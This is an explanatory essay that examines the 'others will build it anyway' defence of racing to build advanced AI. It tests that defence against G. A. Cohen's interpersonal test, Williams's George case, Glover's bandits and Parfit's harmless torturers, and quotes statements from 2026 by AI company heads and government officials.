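# The interpersonal test and the "others will build it anyway" argument

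## What is the "others will build it anyway" argument?

The "others will build it anyway" argument is a defence of building advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who make it often grant that the technology is dangerous, but argue that holding back would not prevent the danger because some other company or country would go ahead. They conclude that they may, or even must, build it too. In this report, "the race argument" means this defence, and "a racer" means a company or state that is trying to build advanced AI quickly. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines as AI agents that at least match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The further goal is superintelligence, which would go well beyond those humans.

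In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are trying to catch up, and the main foreign rivals are Chinese. New models come out every few months and sometimes faster. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, then unreleased, in April. By June the company had Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both of which the White House banned for a couple of weeks over fears about their cybersecurity guard rails, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors. The followers are only months behind. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US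 could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimated in June that the US was six to nine months ahead of China. A month later, Axios described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the race argument is short.

1. A value or principle, for example: if our building AI leaves the world no worse off, we may build it.
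2. A fact: rivals will build advanced AI whatever we do.
3. So we may build it.

The major premise states the value, and the minor premise states the fact. Most public argument about the race concerns the minor premise, perhaps because speakers rarely state the major one.

The minor premise requires more than a forecast that rivals will build it. They might build it only because we do, and then it would be false that they will build it whatever we do. The premise also needs a date, because a rival who would finish in six months gives others much reason to hurry, while one who would finish in twenty years gives them little. It must also specify which rival. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, makes the claim at two levels: if one company stopped, other companies would carry on, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.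 An agreement among American companies would defeat the claim about companies but not the claim about countries.

The minor premise is open to dispute here. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China is plainly building very capable AI, but it can do that without joining such a race. So a speaker who cites Chinese models as proof of the minor premise has shown that a competitor exists, but still has to show that it would soon build the dangerous thing if the United States held back.

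### Three versions

What people call the race argument is really a family of arguments that share the minor premise and differ in the major one.

In the no-difference version, the outcome is the same whether or not we build. The major premise is that nobody does wrong by doing what would have happened without them. Amodei came close to this version in January when he wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast." He offered this as a reason to think that stopping the technology is untenable, and did not conclude that Anthropic's own building was innocent. But some readers took it as a defence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi read the ending of Amodei's essay as affirming a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

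The word "nearly" matters because if others would be a little slower, one company's abstaining gives the world a little more time, and the outcome is not quite the same. How much that matters depends on what people could do with the time. In September Amodei himself wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on safety research. One company's withdrawal might add far less than a year, but any delay contradicts a strict version of the argument, which says that abstaining makes no difference.

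The major premise of the better-hands version is that we should bring about the better outcome where we can. Its minor premise adds that we are safer or more trustworthy than whoever would otherwise get there first. This version drops the claim that nothing changes. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, wrote in TIME in 2023 that some people worry if "we" do not sprint, someone less responsible will. She noted that "we" usually means researchers in the West, or even those in one particular company. Amodei made this argument in September, stating that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Later in the same sentence, Amodei called building it too fast "reckless".

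That example combines two concerns, because an authoritarian power with advanced AI would threaten Americans as well as being bad for the world. In the self-protection version of the argument, the threat to ourselves is the reason to build, and we must build so that rivals cannot dominate us. Its major premise is that we are entitled, or obliged, to keep ourselves from being dominated. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a clear case on 15 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters that a moratorium on AI development would lose "our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. Johnson's "we" is the country, and he concluded that Washington must not stop the companies, not that any company must build. In the same remarks he said that the companies should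 slow down if they wanted to. That fits poorly with the fear of losing the edge, since China would gain as much ground from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish these last two versions by whose good is at stake. The view they reconstruct, in order to attack it, is that a state should race because racing serves its own interests. They point out that a *moral* case for racing must also assume that the state's victory would be much better for the world. They also show that, besides its claim about rivals, the self-protection version assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for complete world domination), and that a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage. If a state that came second could catch up after a few hard years, it would have much less reason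 to fear losing the race.

They then assign payoffs to the outcomes, though only the ranking of the numbers matters. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the outcome where neither races to the one where both do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which commentators often use to describe the AI race.

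It fits the race argument less well than they suppose. A racer with those payoffs doesn't need the minor premise, that rivals will build anyway. It would race even if its rival didn't, because 4 is better than 3, and a state that races for the 4 wants supremacy rather than protection. The premise matters only to a racer that would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, and that builds because it cannot get restraint. Anyone who sincerely offers the self-protection version is therefore saying that they would stop if the others did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

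### "May", "must" and "as fast as we can"

"We must build" is harder to establish than "we may build", though people slide easily from one to the other. To show that we may build, it is enough to show that building makes things no worse than not building, and that whatever makes things no worse is permissible. To show that we must, we need the stronger claims that building makes things *better* and that we have a duty to make them better. The second of these is a much stronger principle, since we commonly think that people are free not to do some of the good they may do. For example, a woman may give a kidney to a stranger, but hardly anyone thinks she has to.

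The no-difference version therefore cannot show that a company must build. If the outcome is the same either way, the argument permits staying out as much as it permits building. A company that says others would build nearly as fast, and concludes that it has no choice, has switched to a different argument. Usually it is relying on the better-hands version without stating the premise that the technology would be in better hands with it than with others.

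The better-hands version can support "must" if there is a duty to secure the better outcome and the difference between the hands is large enough. The self-protection version can too, though more easily for some speakers than for others. A right of self-defence permits people to defend themselves but does not oblige them to. A government also owes its citizens protection, so it can move naturally from "may" to "must", as Johnson does when he appeals to "every American family". A company does not owe anyone national defence in that way. It can say that it is helping its government, but the duty is then the government's, and the company needs to explain how it came to share that duty.

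Whether the argument concludes that we "may" build or that we "must", it doesn't follow that we may build as fast as we can. The minor premise is about whether to build, not how fast. The no-difference version can excuse at most keeping pace with a rival. Suppose that a rival would finish in December 2028 whatever we did. If we finish in the same month, we don't change the date at which the world has to cope with the technology, but if we finish in June, we bring that date forward by six months.

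The other versions do give a reason to be ahead, but only far enough ahead to win. Someone who wants the safer builder to win has no reason to want speed that makes that builder less safe. Amodei made this point in his January essay. He wanted export controls on chips to hold the autocracies back for a few years, so that democratic countries could "spend" the lead on building more carefully while still winning comfortably. If Sacks was right in June about the size of the lead, the United States had six to nine months to use this way, minus whatever margin it wanted to keep.

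A racer will reply that nobody knows the rival's date, and that with so much at stake the only safe course is to go as fast as possible. This has some force, since intelligence about foreign laboratories is poor and a lead of months could vanish before anyone noticed. But the reply leaves out the danger of rushing. Grace pictured a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, but that he can surely sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might go for it. Bob's presence is a real reason for worry, but it doesn't make the ice safer to sprint on. Whether haste is wise depends on questions that Grace listed and the minor premise leaves open, including how much safety a slower pace buys, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond when one party speeds up.

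Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report two arguments for developing AGI quickly. One is that its benefits, such as cures for diseases, are worth more the sooner they come. The other is that research on making AI safe may itself need more capable systems to study and work with. Neither argument depends on rivals, so if these are good reasons for haste, they would also be good reasons in a world with a single developer. President Trump has offered a reason that does depend on rivals. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report his view that winning would help to address the technology's risks. That would connect speed with safety if it were true, but he did not explain how winning would help, and it does nothing to remove the risk that the winner loses control of what it has built.

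### Who makes the argument

Company heads make this argument, as Amodei's essays show, and use it to support particular policies. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Governments make the argument more bluntly. When reporters asked Trump about a slowdown in September, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race.

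Employees have accepted the minor premise but drawn a different conclusion. On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a passage that appears in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone together. The belief that rivals will not stop on their own can thus support a treaty just as well as it supports racing.

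People who don't build AI also make the argument. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Sacks, an investor, warns that overregulation could lose the lead. Critics also cite the argument to explain the companies' behaviour. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the companies build partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will", and partly because they want to make a great deal of money.

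An adviser or critic who says that rivals will build regardless is predicting what other people will do, but a racer who makes the same claim is one of the "others" that its rivals expect to build anyway. This raises the question of whether the argument can still justify racing when racers themselves make it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen devised a test for cases of this kind, which asks whether an argument for a policy could justify that policy when any member of a society makes the argument to any other.

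## What is Cohen's interpersonal test?

Cohen, a socialist who held the chair of social and political theory at Oxford, introduced the interpersonal test in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991). The lectures were about tax, and he gave them as the Tanner Lectures at Stanford University in May of that year.

Three years earlier, Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's finance minister, had cut Britain's top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. In his Budget speech of 15 March 1988 (UK Parliament, *Income tax*), he told MPs that excessive rates "destroy enterprise, encourage avoidance, and drive talent to more hospitable shores overseas". He said lower top rates could in time bring in more revenue. The top 5 percent of taxpayers were already paying a third more in real terms than in 1978–79, although the top rate had since fallen from 83 to 60 percent. Lawson described the loss of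 enterprise and talent as an effect of tax rates, without mentioning that people decide to work less or move abroad.

Dave Nellist, a Labour MP, interrupted with "What about the National Health Service?", and the uproar stopped the sitting for ten minutes. Supporters of the cut had an answer for people like Nellist, which was that poorer people would gain from it too. Cohen calls their case the incentive argument. In outline it runs:

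1. Inequality is acceptable when it makes the worst-off people better off.
2. Talented rich people produce more when the top rate is 40 percent than when it is 60 percent, and the worst off gain as a result.
3. So the government should not put the top rate back up to 60 percent.

The worst off might gain because the extra work yields more tax revenue to spend on them, or because it creates jobs. Cohen's argument allows either explanation.

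Conservatives had other defences of inequality, for example that the rich deserve their money or have a right to it, but people on the left could reject the principles behind them. The major premise of the incentive argument is harder for them to reject, because many of them hold something like it. The liberal philosopher John Rawls gave it a famous form in his difference principle, under which a society should arrange its inequalities "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*). Among the economic systems that respect everyone's basic liberties and give them fair opportunities, it should choose the one that leaves its poorest class best off.

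In 1991 Cohen accepted the difference principle and granted, for the sake of argument, that the rich would work less at 60 percent. He objected that the argument sounds reasonable in its usual impersonal form but much worse when a rich person makes it to a poor one, and he thought this difference revealed something about the argument.

According to Bertram's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), the lectures became the first chapter of Cohen's book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), essentially as he gave them. The book as a whole criticizes Rawls more strongly than the lectures do. Mandle explains in a 2009 review, also titled *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, that Cohen had come to think the difference principle is not a principle of justice, because it mixes equality with efficiency, though he still thought it was often a sensible rule for running a society. The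 interpersonal test doesn't depend on this change of mind, because a person can apply it to an argument whether or not they accept the argument's major premise.

### The kidnapper

Cohen's main example is a kidnapper who will free a child only for money. A friend of the family might argue that the parents should pay, and so might the kidnapper.

| | The friend | The kidnapper, to the parents |
|---|---|---|
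| Major premise | Children should be with their parents. | Children should be with their parents. |
| Minor premise | The kidnapper will return this child only if the parents pay him. | I will return your child only if you pay me. |
| Conclusion | So the parents should pay him. | So you should pay me. |

The arguments in the two columns differ only in their pronouns. Both speakers appeal to the same principle and the same fact, and the conclusion follows equally well from them, so the kidnapper's argument is sound if the friend's is.

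The parents may have good reason to pay, even when the kidnapper is the one who points it out. Cohen acknowledges that paying may encourage more kidnapping and that it gives in to a vile threat, but he thinks it is often right to pay anyway because so much is at stake. The kidnapper may even do the parents a service if they didn't yet know how to get their child back. Cohen imagines a scatterbrained kidnapper who suddenly remembers, with some concern for the family, that he has forgotten to tell them.

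Even so, the kidnapper disgraces himself when he says "you should pay me", and the friend doesn't. The difference is that the kidnapper makes the minor premise true. The parents could ask two questions about that premise. They can ask anybody who asserts it "How do you know?", and the friend can answer by showing them the ransom note. They could also ask "What justifies its being so?" The friend doesn't have to answer that, since she didn't cause the child's captivity. The kidnapper does have to answer it, because he could let the child go tonight, and he has no answer.

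Cohen argues that the kidnapper ought to be ashamed to use this argument *because* he is responsible for one of its premises. This is a narrower point than that he is behaving badly, which we know without hearing him argue. Most of the wrong lies in the kidnapping, with very little in the speech.

### Other reasons why the speaker matters

An argument can work for one speaker but not for another in many more ordinary cases, and Cohen lists several to set them apart.

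Sometimes the trouble is ignorance. A driver from California turns right at a red light where that is illegal. A bystander can excuse him by saying he doesn't know the local rule, but the driver can't offer that excuse at that moment, because he would have to know the rule to offer it. Sometimes the trouble is tactlessness. A man whose car is being repaired can grumble to a friend about spending hours on the bus, but the same complaint sounds feeble when he makes it to a passenger without a car who takes that bus every day. And sometimes it is hypocrisy, as when a boss who routinely cheats on his taxes scolds an employee for taking small sums from the petty cash.

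The hypocrite is the easiest of these to confuse with the kidnapper, since both have done wrong and are badly placed to lecture anyone. The difference is that the boss's tax evasion is not a premise of his argument. His case rests on the employee's having taken the money, so it would be just as good if he paid all his back taxes. The kidnapper's argument would fail if he released the child, because its minor premise would then be false.

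In the debate about AI, critics often accuse company heads of hypocrisy for warning about a technology they are building. That complaint resembles the employee's. It may be fair, but it doesn't weaken the race argument. To raise Cohen's kind of objection, a critic would have to show that the companies' own conduct helps make a premise of the race argument true.

Cohen's later paper *Casting the First Stone* (2006) is about who can and who can't condemn terrorists. It opens with an Israeli ambassador's statement that no grievance can justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. A listener might fully agree with the statement and still question whether the ambassador is in a position to make it. The interpersonal test, by contrast, applies to arguments that recommend a policy, and it is meant to find a fault in the argument itself.

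### From the kidnapper to public policy

Most arguments for public policies include a prediction about how people will behave. For example, a government expects landlords to build if it changes the planning rules, or doctors to stay if it raises their pay. Usually we ask only whether the prediction is correct. Cohen also asks whether the people would be justified in behaving that way. If they would not, the argument may still justify the policy, but it does not give what he calls a *comprehensive justification*.

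The parents who pay the ransom have a justification, but not a comprehensive one. The same is true of laws against burglary, which make sense only because some people would otherwise break into houses without justification. Cohen regards this as a harmless consequence of his definition. Our need for such laws shows that something is wrong with society, but it would be silly to infer that we should repeal them.

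Cohen's interpersonal test checks whether an argument can provide a comprehensive justification for a policy. We imagine members of a society presenting the argument to one another, in every combination of speaker and listener, and ask whether it could justify the policy each time. If it fails in even one case, such as when a particular group presents it, then it does not provide a comprehensive justification, even when somebody else presents it.

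An argument could fail the test in more than one way, but Cohen uses only the one that the kidnapper illustrates: the speaker cannot meet a demand for justification that other speakers do not face. A speaker who refuses to explain himself has not necessarily failed the test, because he may be able to justify his conduct but prefer to keep his reasons private.

We could ask whether the predicted conduct is justified without imagining a conversation, and Cohen admits that in the kidnapper's case the test is a roundabout way of proving something obvious. The test is more useful where the third person makes a choice look like a fact of nature. Cohen takes an example from his own profession. British academics used to argue that the government should raise their pay because otherwise they would leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Cohen noticed that many who were themselves inclined to leave would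 say "Academics will go abroad" and not "We'll go abroad". The first wording let them avoid the question of whether they ought to go.

That question is fair only if the academics owe their fellow citizens an answer. The "community" in Cohen's title is a *justificatory community*, which he defines as a group of people among whom a norm of comprehensive justification prevails. Members don't always live up to the norm, but when a policy depends on what some of them will do, the others think it proper to ask those people for a justification, and it detracts from the community if they have none. Members don't have to feel any special warmth towards each other. Vrousalis (2012), in *Jazz Bands, Camping Trips and Decommodification*, distinguishes justificatory community from communal reciprocity, the other general form of community that he finds in Cohen's work.

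Cohen uses foreign bankers as an example of people outside such a community. In the 1960s and 1970s, Harold Wilson's governments defended some of their economic policies by pointing to the "gnomes of Zurich", international bankers who would supposedly punish Britain if it changed course. British ministers might have thought that the bankers should behave better, but they would not have thought it their place to call on them to do so. Instead, they planned for what the bankers would do. Cohen says that people who refuse to justify themselves to their fellow citizens, claiming not to be accountable to them, are asking for the same treatment. They want the rest of us to regard them as we might regard Martians, whose behaviour we should prepare for but with whom we can't expect to reason.

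The test does not settle who belongs in a community with whom. Some people think that the rich and poor of one country owe each other no such justification, so they can disregard it when an argument fails the test. Others think that all human beings owe it to one another, so the test also applies to what rich countries say to poor ones, or to what Moscow's generals might say to the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement, another of Cohen's examples. Cohen believes, though he doesn't defend the view, that a society is less democratic if it lacks justificatory community. He thinks people do not really make policy together if the policy has to accommodate conduct that some of them cannot justify to the rest.

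### The rich address the poor

The incentive argument fails for the same reason as the kidnapper's only if talented rich people make its minor premise true and cannot justify doing so.

The first claim would be false if the rich were *unable* to work as hard at a 60 percent tax, because then they could not make the premise false by choosing differently. Cohen considers two reasons they might be unable to. The first is that an executive might need expensive leisure to recover between working days. Cohen replies that the executive could afford whatever leisure he strictly needs from his income after the tax. The second is that the rich might need the *prospect* of a large reward to motivate them. Cohen thinks this is mostly untrue. Where it is true, he suspects the cause is that the rich are used to high pay or believe they have a right to it. Neither the habit nor the belief can support an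 argument that is supposed to show why they should have the money.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that motivation isn't always under our control. A runner may need a competitor beside him to run his best time, however sincerely he tries to run as fast alone. Cohen accepted that he had not ruled out something similar for pay, and that ruling it out would require a psychology of egalitarian societies that nobody had yet worked out. So his first claim rests partly on a judgement about human nature that he found plausible but could not prove. Another difficulty was that no single rich person makes the premise true. Cohen answered it by comparing each of them to one member of a large band of kidnappers.

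Some high earners may be bluffing, because they enjoy their work or love money so much that they would carry on just as before if the tax went up. If most were bluffing, the incentive argument would fail for a simpler reason, which is that its minor premise would be false. Cohen sets the bluffers aside and focuses on people who mean what they say.

To examine the second claim, Cohen imagines a group of managers and professionals speaking to low-paid workers, unemployed people and others who depend on the state. The group argues that policy should help the worst off, who in this case are their listeners. If the top tax rate goes back up to 60 percent, the managers and professionals will work less and their listeners will be worse off, so they conclude that the rate should stay where it is.

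To see what is odd about this, suppose a manager earns £100,000 if she works as hard as she does now and £60,000 if she cuts back. For simplicity, she pays one rate of tax on all of it.

| | Tax she pays | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Works as now, taxed at 60 percent | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| Works as now, taxed at 40 percent | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Works less, taxed at 60 percent | £36,000 | £24,000 |

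If the government spends the tax on the poor, the top row is best for them and the bottom row is worst. The incentive argument compares only the second and third rows. Of these two, the poor get £4,000 more under the lower rate, so the manager can truthfully say that it is better for them. But the top row would give them £20,000 more than the second, and the argument leaves it out only because she would not choose it.

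So a poor person can ask her: "If you went on working as you do now at 60 percent, you would still be much better off than we are. What justifies your plan to work less?" She can't answer that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because she is one of the people who make it necessary, and the poor person is asking her to justify that.

She could also reply that the extra work would make her life miserable, or that everybody may look after their own interests to some extent, and Cohen grants that these replies have some force. Nor does he argue here against people who add that the rich deserve their high pay or have a right to whatever the market will give them. He criticizes what he calls the "naked" incentive argument, which makes no such claims. Its supporters saw this as a strength because they didn't need a controversial premise about who deserves what. Cohen replies that without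 such a premise, the rich have little to say when the poor ask their question.

A poor person who accepts the argument can treat the behaviour of the rich as a given, as the parents treat the kidnapper's, and decide that low taxes are the best he can get, but the manager cannot treat her own choices that way. If he tells a friend that the rich demand too much, the friend can fairly reply, "That has nothing to do with me. The fact is that they do." If he says it to the manager and she replies, "That has nothing to do with me. The fact is that we do," she makes no sense. Cohen describes a rich man sitting in his living room and explaining, in the detached tone of a sociologist, why the poor should vote against taxing the rich, though he is partly announcing what he himself intends to do.

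People who use the argument in this way are also inconsistent. If the managers cared about the worst off as much as their major premise implies, they would be less inclined to cut back their work when the tax went up. Cohen mentions the film *Ruthless People*, in which kidnappers are outraged that their hostage's husband doesn't want to pay for her return. Holbo (2009), in *Justice For We But Not For Me!*, compares this inconsistency to Moore's paradox, G. E. Moore's observation that "It's raining, but I don't believe it" may be true of a man although he can't sincerely say it. Holbo suggests that the difference principle might likewise be true although many rich people can't sincerely affirm it, because their behaviour shows that they don't believe it or don't care about justice.

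The comparison is good, but it captures only part of Cohen's claim. The inconsistency depends on how the speaker words his major premise. Cohen points out that a kidnapper could remove it by replacing "Children should be with their parents" with "Parents should pay to retrieve kidnapped children." He could sincerely believe the new premise, and nothing in his conduct would suggest otherwise. But he would still be making his minor premise true, and he would be unable to justify doing so. A racer might likewise choose a major premise that is consistent with racing, and he would still have to justify whatever he had done to make the minor premise true.

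### Judging the argument

Cohen moves from what the rich cannot justify to a verdict on the incentive argument in four steps:

1. The talented rich cannot justify the fact that the minor premise is true.
2. If they cannot justify that fact, they cannot use the argument to justify inequality.
3. If they cannot use it to justify inequality, nobody can use it as a justification within a community.
4. If nobody can use it as a justification within a community, then anyone who does use it is, in effect, representing society as lacking community.

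The first step is a moral claim about a particular group of people, and the case against the incentive argument depends heavily on it. The second step applies the lesson of the kidnapper. The third extends the failure beyond the rich, and it relies on Cohen's definition of justificatory community. If members of a community owe one another comprehensive justifications, then an argument that some of them could not honestly put to the others cannot serve as a justification for them all.

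The fourth step is surprising because it applies to speakers who have done nothing wrong. An economist on a modest salary might recommend low taxes because the rich will otherwise work less. She does not make her minor premise true, and nobody can reasonably ask her to justify it. She may even disapprove of the rich people she is describing. But whether or not she notices, she is describing a society in which some people behave in ways they cannot justify to others, and she is proposing that everyone else plan around them.

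This is why Cohen says that the test is for judging the argument. He imagines rich people presenting it because that makes the feature easier to see, and he says that their moral character is not his main concern. Many of them benefit from a practice they have had little reason to think about, and he does not claim that they are as bad as kidnappers. The argument also still fails the test if the rich person presenting it is an exception to it. A surgeon who would happily work as hard at 60 percent can tell the poor that *other* surgeons would not, and nobody could fault him for it. But Cohen thinks that if the argument were fit for use within a community, a surgeon could give it without having to add that he was not one of the people it described.

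If every argument for a policy fails the test, Cohen concludes that the policy itself shows a lack of justificatory community, but he allows that it may have other things in its favor. Where the rich really will not work without high pay, he thinks it would be reckless to take the pay away. He cites Nikolai Bukharin, the Bolshevik leader who urged the kulaks, the better-off peasants, to enrich themselves. Cohen says he would have told them the same, without supposing that justice demanded it.

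Anyone applying Cohen's test to the race argument has to establish his two claims for racers: that they make the argument's minor premise true, and that they cannot justify doing so. The first claim is harder to establish for a racer than for a kidnapper, whose minor premise is about what he himself will do unless the parents pay. The racer's minor premise is that his rivals will build advanced AI whatever he does. If that is strictly true, it is hard to see how his own choices could have made it true.

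## Is a builder excused because someone else would have built it?

Suppose the minor premise is strictly true, and rivals will build advanced AI whatever one company does. According to the no-difference version of the race argument, that company then does nothing wrong by building it too. Philosophers have debated this kind of excuse since at least the 1970s, mostly using weapons as their example, and they disagree about whether it works even when its factual claims are true.

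### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He approached George partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

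The older chemist treats two arguments as one. The first is that George's refusal would change nothing, and the second is that it would be better for George to do the work than someone else. A utilitarian, who judges an act by the total good and harm that result, will find both persuasive. The research goes ahead either way, but if George takes the job, it goes more slowly and his children are better off. For a utilitarian, then, George should take the job, and Williams says that a utilitarian must find this answer obvious.

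Williams thinks it is the wrong answer for George. He objects that the comparison of outcomes, which he doesn't dispute, leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's. If a man has built his life around opposing such weapons, Williams thinks it absurd to demand that he set that conviction aside because of what another chemist plans to do.

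Williams shows that utilitarians can't reach his verdict by counting the misery George would feel in the laboratory. If taking the job is right, then George's misery comes from a mistaken belief that it is wrong, and a consistent utilitarian can't give much weight to feelings that rest on a mistake.

Williams accepts that it may sometimes be right to do a terrible thing to prevent someone else from doing worse. In his companion case, a botanist called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one captive himself, the captain will free the rest. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious.

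A racer will prefer to be compared with Jim. Someone who joins an AI company for the salary and hopes to slow the work a little looks like George, whereas someone who believes that his company could save nineteen lives in twenty looks more like Jim. But Jim knows what the captain will do, and the captives in front of him are begging him to accept. The racer can only forecast what his rivals will do, and most of the people whose lives are at stake haven't asked him to do anything.

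### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover, who is sympathetic to judging acts by their results, examined the excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). He begins with a scientist who takes up work on chemical weapons and says, truly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or someone running a gas chamber at Belsen, since somebody else could always be found to do the job. Few of us take the excuse seriously in those cases, yet it is hard to say what is wrong with it if only consequences matter.

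Glover separates the claim that my act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first claim with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits are hungry again but now have some moral qualms. They see that every bowl contains a hundred beans and that nobody would notice losing one, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers have lost their whole lunch again.

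Glover proposes a principle of divisibility to avoid the bandits' conclusion. When many acts add up to a harm that is a matter of degree, we should count each act as causing a fraction of the harm, even if nobody could notice that fraction by itself. If a hundred such acts together make a noticeable difference, each has done a hundredth of the harm. He contrasts this with elections, where there is a sharp line between winning and losing. A vote that doesn't carry a candidate across that line has no effect on the result, so the principle doesn't apply.

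The principle doesn't apply to the scientist, though. In Glover's raid, a bandit who stays at home leaves one bean in every bowl. But if a hundred-and-first bandit were waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stayed at home, the bowls would be emptied anyway. The principle divides a harm among the acts that add to it, and an act that merely replaces another adds nothing. Glover therefore treats "someone else will do it" as a separate problem. He is willing to accept the implication that an act isn't wrong if it would genuinely make no difference, a conclusion stated bluntly in *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College.

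One reply is that the bandit who ate the beans still ate them, no matter who was waiting outside. In the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Katz argues similarly that a shopper's purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even when so many other purchases contribute that this one makes no difference. That seems right about causation, but someone who cares only about outcomes will ask why a contribution matters if removing it would improve nothing. Katz accepts that the question of why the shopper shouldn't contribute remains open.

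Many people would ask the scientist, "What if everyone did that?" Glover doesn't think this helps. He follows the philosopher David Lyons in arguing that we have to describe accurately what everyone is supposed to be doing. If every scientist took a weapons job *that an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take*, nothing would change. We can get a different answer by leaving out what the others will do, but then we may get bad advice. In Glover's example, a state in a balance of terror ignores how other states will respond, decides that it ought to disarm, and is wiped out.

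He thinks it more promising to look at side effects. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicant probably wouldn't have done. His refusal may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, whereas the other applicant, if turned down, would only complain about the lack of jobs. If the scientist instead takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

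Glover admits that these considerations won't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job prospects might have a good case for taking the job. A leading AI company is in a different position, since the whole industry would notice if it stopped, and its engineers could easily find other work.

### Torturers and kidnappers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they left the victim in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

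Parfit concludes that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. Glover's principle implies the same, since each torturer adds a thousandth of each victim's pain. But Parfit also defends a broader principle, that even an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He applies this to two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him, and he would have lived if neither had fired.

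The race to build advanced AI is more like the case of the two gunmen than George's job. George's rival will enter the laboratory only if George stays out, whereas the AI companies are all building at once. Each company may be right that withdrawing alone wouldn't prevent the danger, because the others would continue, but they would prevent it if they all withdrew.

Cohen draws on Parfit's case to defend his comparison of each talented rich person to one member of a large band of kidnappers. Any member could say that changing his mind would make little or no difference, because the others would still hold the child. But if he tells the parents that paying "us" is the only way to get their child back, he isn't justified just because the band could hold the child without him.

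Cohen's general claim is that if it would be unjustifiable for one person to cause a result alone, a person's part in causing it doesn't become justifiable merely because many others also cause it. He allows that such a person might be less responsible than someone who caused it alone. The rich, unlike the kidnappers, are not an organised group, but he cites the harmless torturers to show that the claim doesn't require one. This matters for AI because the companies compete with one another and have no common plan.

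Applied to a racer, Cohen's claim implies that the no-difference version adds very little to the racer's justification. If a single developer with no rivals couldn't justify building advanced AI at the present level of risk, then a company can't justify doing so merely by pointing out that it is one of several developers. If the single developer could justify it, perhaps because the benefits are worth the risk, then the company can give the same justification without mentioning its rivals.

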